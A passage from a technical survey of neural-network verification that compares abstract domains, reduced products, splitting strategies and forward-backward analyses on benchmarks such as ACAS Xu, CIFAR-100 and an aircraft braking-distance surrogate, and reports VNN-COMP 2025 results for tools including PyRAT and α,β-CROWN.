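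The tighter domain helps much more without input splitting. On ACAS Xu, it proves 38 additional properties in a single pass but only 5 once PyRAT can split inputs, although it also shortens the total time from 3,377 to 2,921 seconds. On LinearizeNN, input splitting removes the difference, and plain zonotopes finish sooner. The fairness experiments showed a similar pattern: the product's advantage shrank as Libra made the regions smaller.

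On CIFAR-100, constrained zonotopes prove robustness for 8 images in one pass. Input splitting does not increase that number, while splitting on ReLUs raises it to 32. A robustness verifier for images therefore depends more on its relaxation, because shrinking the input region takes a lot of computation. So reduced products are more promising for images, provided that their domains improve on each other there.

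The zero for plain zonotopes on CIFAR-100 understates their ability. Kaulen and colleagues report that the benchmark's designers removed every image that CROWN's bounds alone could prove robust and kept about 18% of images with known counterexamples. The remaining images are therefore ones on which a single pass with simple linear bounds tends to fail. PyRAT ran these tests on a GPU, where it can't control the direction of rounding, so the 32 proofs hold only if rounding errors don't affect them.

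None of these rows compares a product with its member domains. PyRAT adds intervals to every analysis by default, so the row for plain zonotopes presumably describes a product of zonotopes and intervals. Measuring what the combination contributes would require the same run with intervals switched off, and ideally another with DeepPoly added. The tables compare relaxations and splitting strategies, which indicates how useful tighter bounds are but not whether sharing bounds is a good way to get them.

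Loose bounds can be enough if developers train the network with verification in mind. In an industrial project, PyRAT checked image classifiers that took 224 × 224 pixel inputs and had been trained using abstract interpretation. The classifiers were 95% accurate, and PyRAT proved them robust to small input changes for more than 90% of the test images.

### A functional property that needs the exchange

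Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* compares a reduced product with the individual domains it combines, using a toy network that estimates how far an aircraft will roll after touching down. Such networks are called surrogates because they replace a slower calculation. The toy network has six inputs (weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and runway slope) and four hidden layers of three ReLUs each.

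The two outputs compare the estimated distance with a runway length of 2,500. The first output is the runway length minus the distance, and the second is the negative of the first. If the first is larger, the aircraft can land, and otherwise it should go around. The property requires the first output to be larger for all inputs between −1 and 1, so a verifier has to show that the difference between the outputs is positive:

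| Analysis | Bounds on the difference |
|---|---|
| Intervals | [−6171.35, 5000] |
| Symbolic domain | [−6171.35, 5000] |
| DeepPoly | [−1424.80, 9072.12] |
| All three, intersected at the end | [−1424.80, 5000] |
| Symbolic domain and DeepPoly, reduced product | [670.04, 5000] |

Only the reduced product proves the property. Intersecting the separate results leaves the lower bound at −1424.80, so the proof depends on exchanging bounds during the analysis. This is direct evidence for Mazzucato and Urban's 2021 argument that products should also help with functional properties, although it comes from one network with 12 ReLUs.

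This proof does not need the symbolic domain. Eleven of the twelve ReLUs really take both signs, so the symbolic domain must replace each of them with a fresh variable. No terms cancel afterwards, so its bounds are the same as the interval bounds at every neuron. A product of intervals and DeepPoly also gives the lower bound 670.04. For this network, the whole gain therefore comes from facts that plain intervals can supply, which the fairness experiments had left open.

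The gain starts in the second hidden layer. The first neuron there adds ReLU outputs with positive weights and subtracts 3.49, so its value can't fall below −3.49. DeepPoly alone gives a lower bound of −8.71, because its relaxation allows one of those ReLU outputs to be negative. The tighter bound from intervals lowers the upper line for the next ReLU, and the improvement accumulates over the following layers. For one neuron in the last hidden layer, DeepPoly's upper bound drops from 162.09 to 96.29. This neuron has a weight of about −33 in the difference between the outputs.

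Urban also checks a property that has the same form as dependency fairness: changing only the altitude must not change the decision. The runway is shorter here, at 1,864. The method is Libra's. With L = 1 and U = 2, coverage depends on the domain and on how the verifier chooses the input to split:

| Domain | Splitting by input range | Splitting by influence |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 46.9% | not reported |
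| Symbolic domain | 46.9% | not reported |
| DeepPoly | 68.8% | 87.5% |
| Symbolic domain and DeepPoly, reduced product | 90.6% | 90.6% |

The last column uses ReCIPH, a heuristic also available in PyRAT that uses the coefficients of the symbolic bounds to estimate how much each input affects the output. The product leads DeepPoly by 21.8 percentage points with the simpler splitting but by only 3.1 with ReCIPH. With L = 0.5, both domains cover the whole input space. The product is then slightly faster than DeepPoly with the simpler splitting (2.10 seconds compared with 2.60 for U = 2), and the two take equally long with ReCIPH. Better splitting and a better domain partly substitute for each other, as they did on the Adult data.

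On the same network, splitting the input region can also make DeepPoly's bounds worse. DeepPoly puts the first output between −1,362 and 3,886 over the whole region, but between −2,159 and 4,480 over one of the smaller pieces.

In a third experiment, the product does no better than DeepPoly alone. The aim is to explain one decision by finding a small set of inputs that, when fixed, guarantees the decision however the other inputs vary. Fixing the altitude alone is enough, but a verifier with loose bounds can prove the guarantee only for larger sets. Intervals require fixing three inputs, while DeepPoly and the product require fixing the same two.

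### Combining analyses in sequence

Some tools combine domains by trying one after another. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, first searches for counterexamples by simulation. If it finds none, it bounds the outputs with a coarse approximation, then with a finer one that uses zonotopes as a filter to reduce the work, and finally with an exact analysis where that is feasible. Its main domain is the star set, which, much like a constrained zonotope, describes a region by linear constraints and uses linear programming to find bounds.

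The star-set verifier nnenum also uses several levels of abstraction. According to Kaulen and colleagues, its developers have added preliminary support for one lower and one upper linear bound per neuron, as in DeepPoly, alongside zonotopes. Marabou similarly uses symbolic bounds to support its exact search.

Running domains in sequence saves time because easy problems never reach the slowest domain. It gives tighter bounds than the best single domain only if later passes reuse ranges from earlier ones. In the braking-distance example, intervals, the symbolic domain and DeepPoly would all fail if run one after another without this reuse.

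### Combining a forward and a backward analysis

Another approach, from *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), combines two analyses that start from opposite ends of the network. It is designed for graph neural networks that decide which computing job a cluster should run next, and that repeatedly pass information between connected jobs. Written out as ordinary layers, such a network typically has more than 100 layers, while most verifiers target networks with fewer than 20. The error of a forward analysis can grow exponentially with depth.

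Their verifier, vegas, alternates between two passes:

1. The forward pass runs DeepPoly from the input region to the outputs. If this proves the property, the analysis ends.
2. Otherwise, the backward pass assumes that the property fails and works from the outputs towards the inputs. At each layer, it solves up to two linear programs per neuron to find which values are compatible with a violation.
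3. If no value of some neuron satisfies both passes, no input can violate the property. If such values exist for every neuron, the next forward pass uses the narrower ranges.

In a worked example, the network has two inputs in [0, 1], two hidden layers and two scores, and the property to prove is that a given score is always larger than the other. The network uses leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero. DeepPoly alone can't prove the property. If the property were violated, the upper bound of one neuron in the last hidden layer would drop to −0.275. This neuron would always be negative, so its activation function would be linear and need no relaxation. A neuron in the first hidden layer would also have to lie between −7.5 and −1.5. This range doesn't overlap with the one from the forward pass, so the property is true.

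The two passes share concrete bounds, as Libra's domains do, but the backward pass also contributes the property, which no forward domain has. It can use a requirement on a later neuron to narrow the range of an earlier one, whereas information in Libra's product only moves forward. The method extends the idea behind the spurious-region refinement that Yang and colleagues applied to DeepPoly, and it works with other forward domains, such as zonotopes. A reduced product could also serve as the forward analysis.

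Wu and colleagues report that vegas was significantly more precise and more scalable than baselines built on existing verifiers. They used it on Decima, a scheduler of this kind, to check whether users can get their jobs scheduled earlier by misreporting them. In many cases, but not all, they proved that users can't. Solving the linear programs takes extra time, although a verifier can solve those for one layer in parallel. According to Wu and colleagues, the extra time is usually worthwhile on problems that would otherwise need a long search.

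### Results of the 2025 competition

VNN-COMP runs all tools on machines of equal cost with a time limit for each problem. In 2025, seven tools completed it. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong answer cost 150. The organisers then scaled the results so that the best tool on each of the 16 regular benchmarks got 100 points. One of the seven tools, SobolBox, relies on sampling and does not produce sound proofs. For the other six, Kaulen and colleagues report these results:

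| Tool | Main technique | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Optimised linear bounds, branch and bound | 1566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | Clause learning from logic solvers, with abstraction | 1430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, splitting inputs and ReLUs | 987.2 | 926 | 946 |
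| NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 747 | 354 |
| nnenum | Star sets with zonotopes and linear bounds | 740.3 | 810 | 786 |

α,β-CROWN led on almost every kind of problem. The organisers also computed scores with a small tolerance for rounding when they checked counterexamples. Under that rule, α,β-CROWN scored 1600.0, the maximum, so it was first or joint first on all 16 benchmarks. These include ACAS Xu and LinearizeNN, with their few inputs, as well as CIFAR-100. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools seem to be converging on linear bound propagation on GPUs together with branch and bound.

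PyRAT found 94% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved only 72% as many properties. The bounds matter most for proofs, since a tool can find counterexamples by testing inputs. But the gap can't be due to the domains alone, because α,β-CROWN optimises the slopes of its relaxations and had a GPU, while PyRAT ran on 64 virtual CPUs without one.

PyRAT came second in the 2024 competition. Lemesle and colleagues report that it timed out on about 500 more problems than α,β-CROWN, and that around 400 of these were true properties it failed to prove. They found that it was weaker mainly on networks with many inputs, such as CIFAR-100, and attributed this to the way it selects ReLUs for splitting. It did particularly well on problems with few inputs, which they explain by the fact that zonotopes require little computation and by a well-tuned input-splitting method.

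The penalty for wrong answers matters especially for a tool that shares bounds, since errors spread between its domains. Under the strict rule for counterexamples, PyRAT and α,β-CROWN had no incorrect results, while NeuralSAT had 5 and CORA had 2. With the small tolerance, the organisers accepted more counterexamples, and incorrect results rose to 2 for PyRAT, 17 for NeuralSAT, 19 for NNV and 20 for CORA, while α,β-CROWN still had none.
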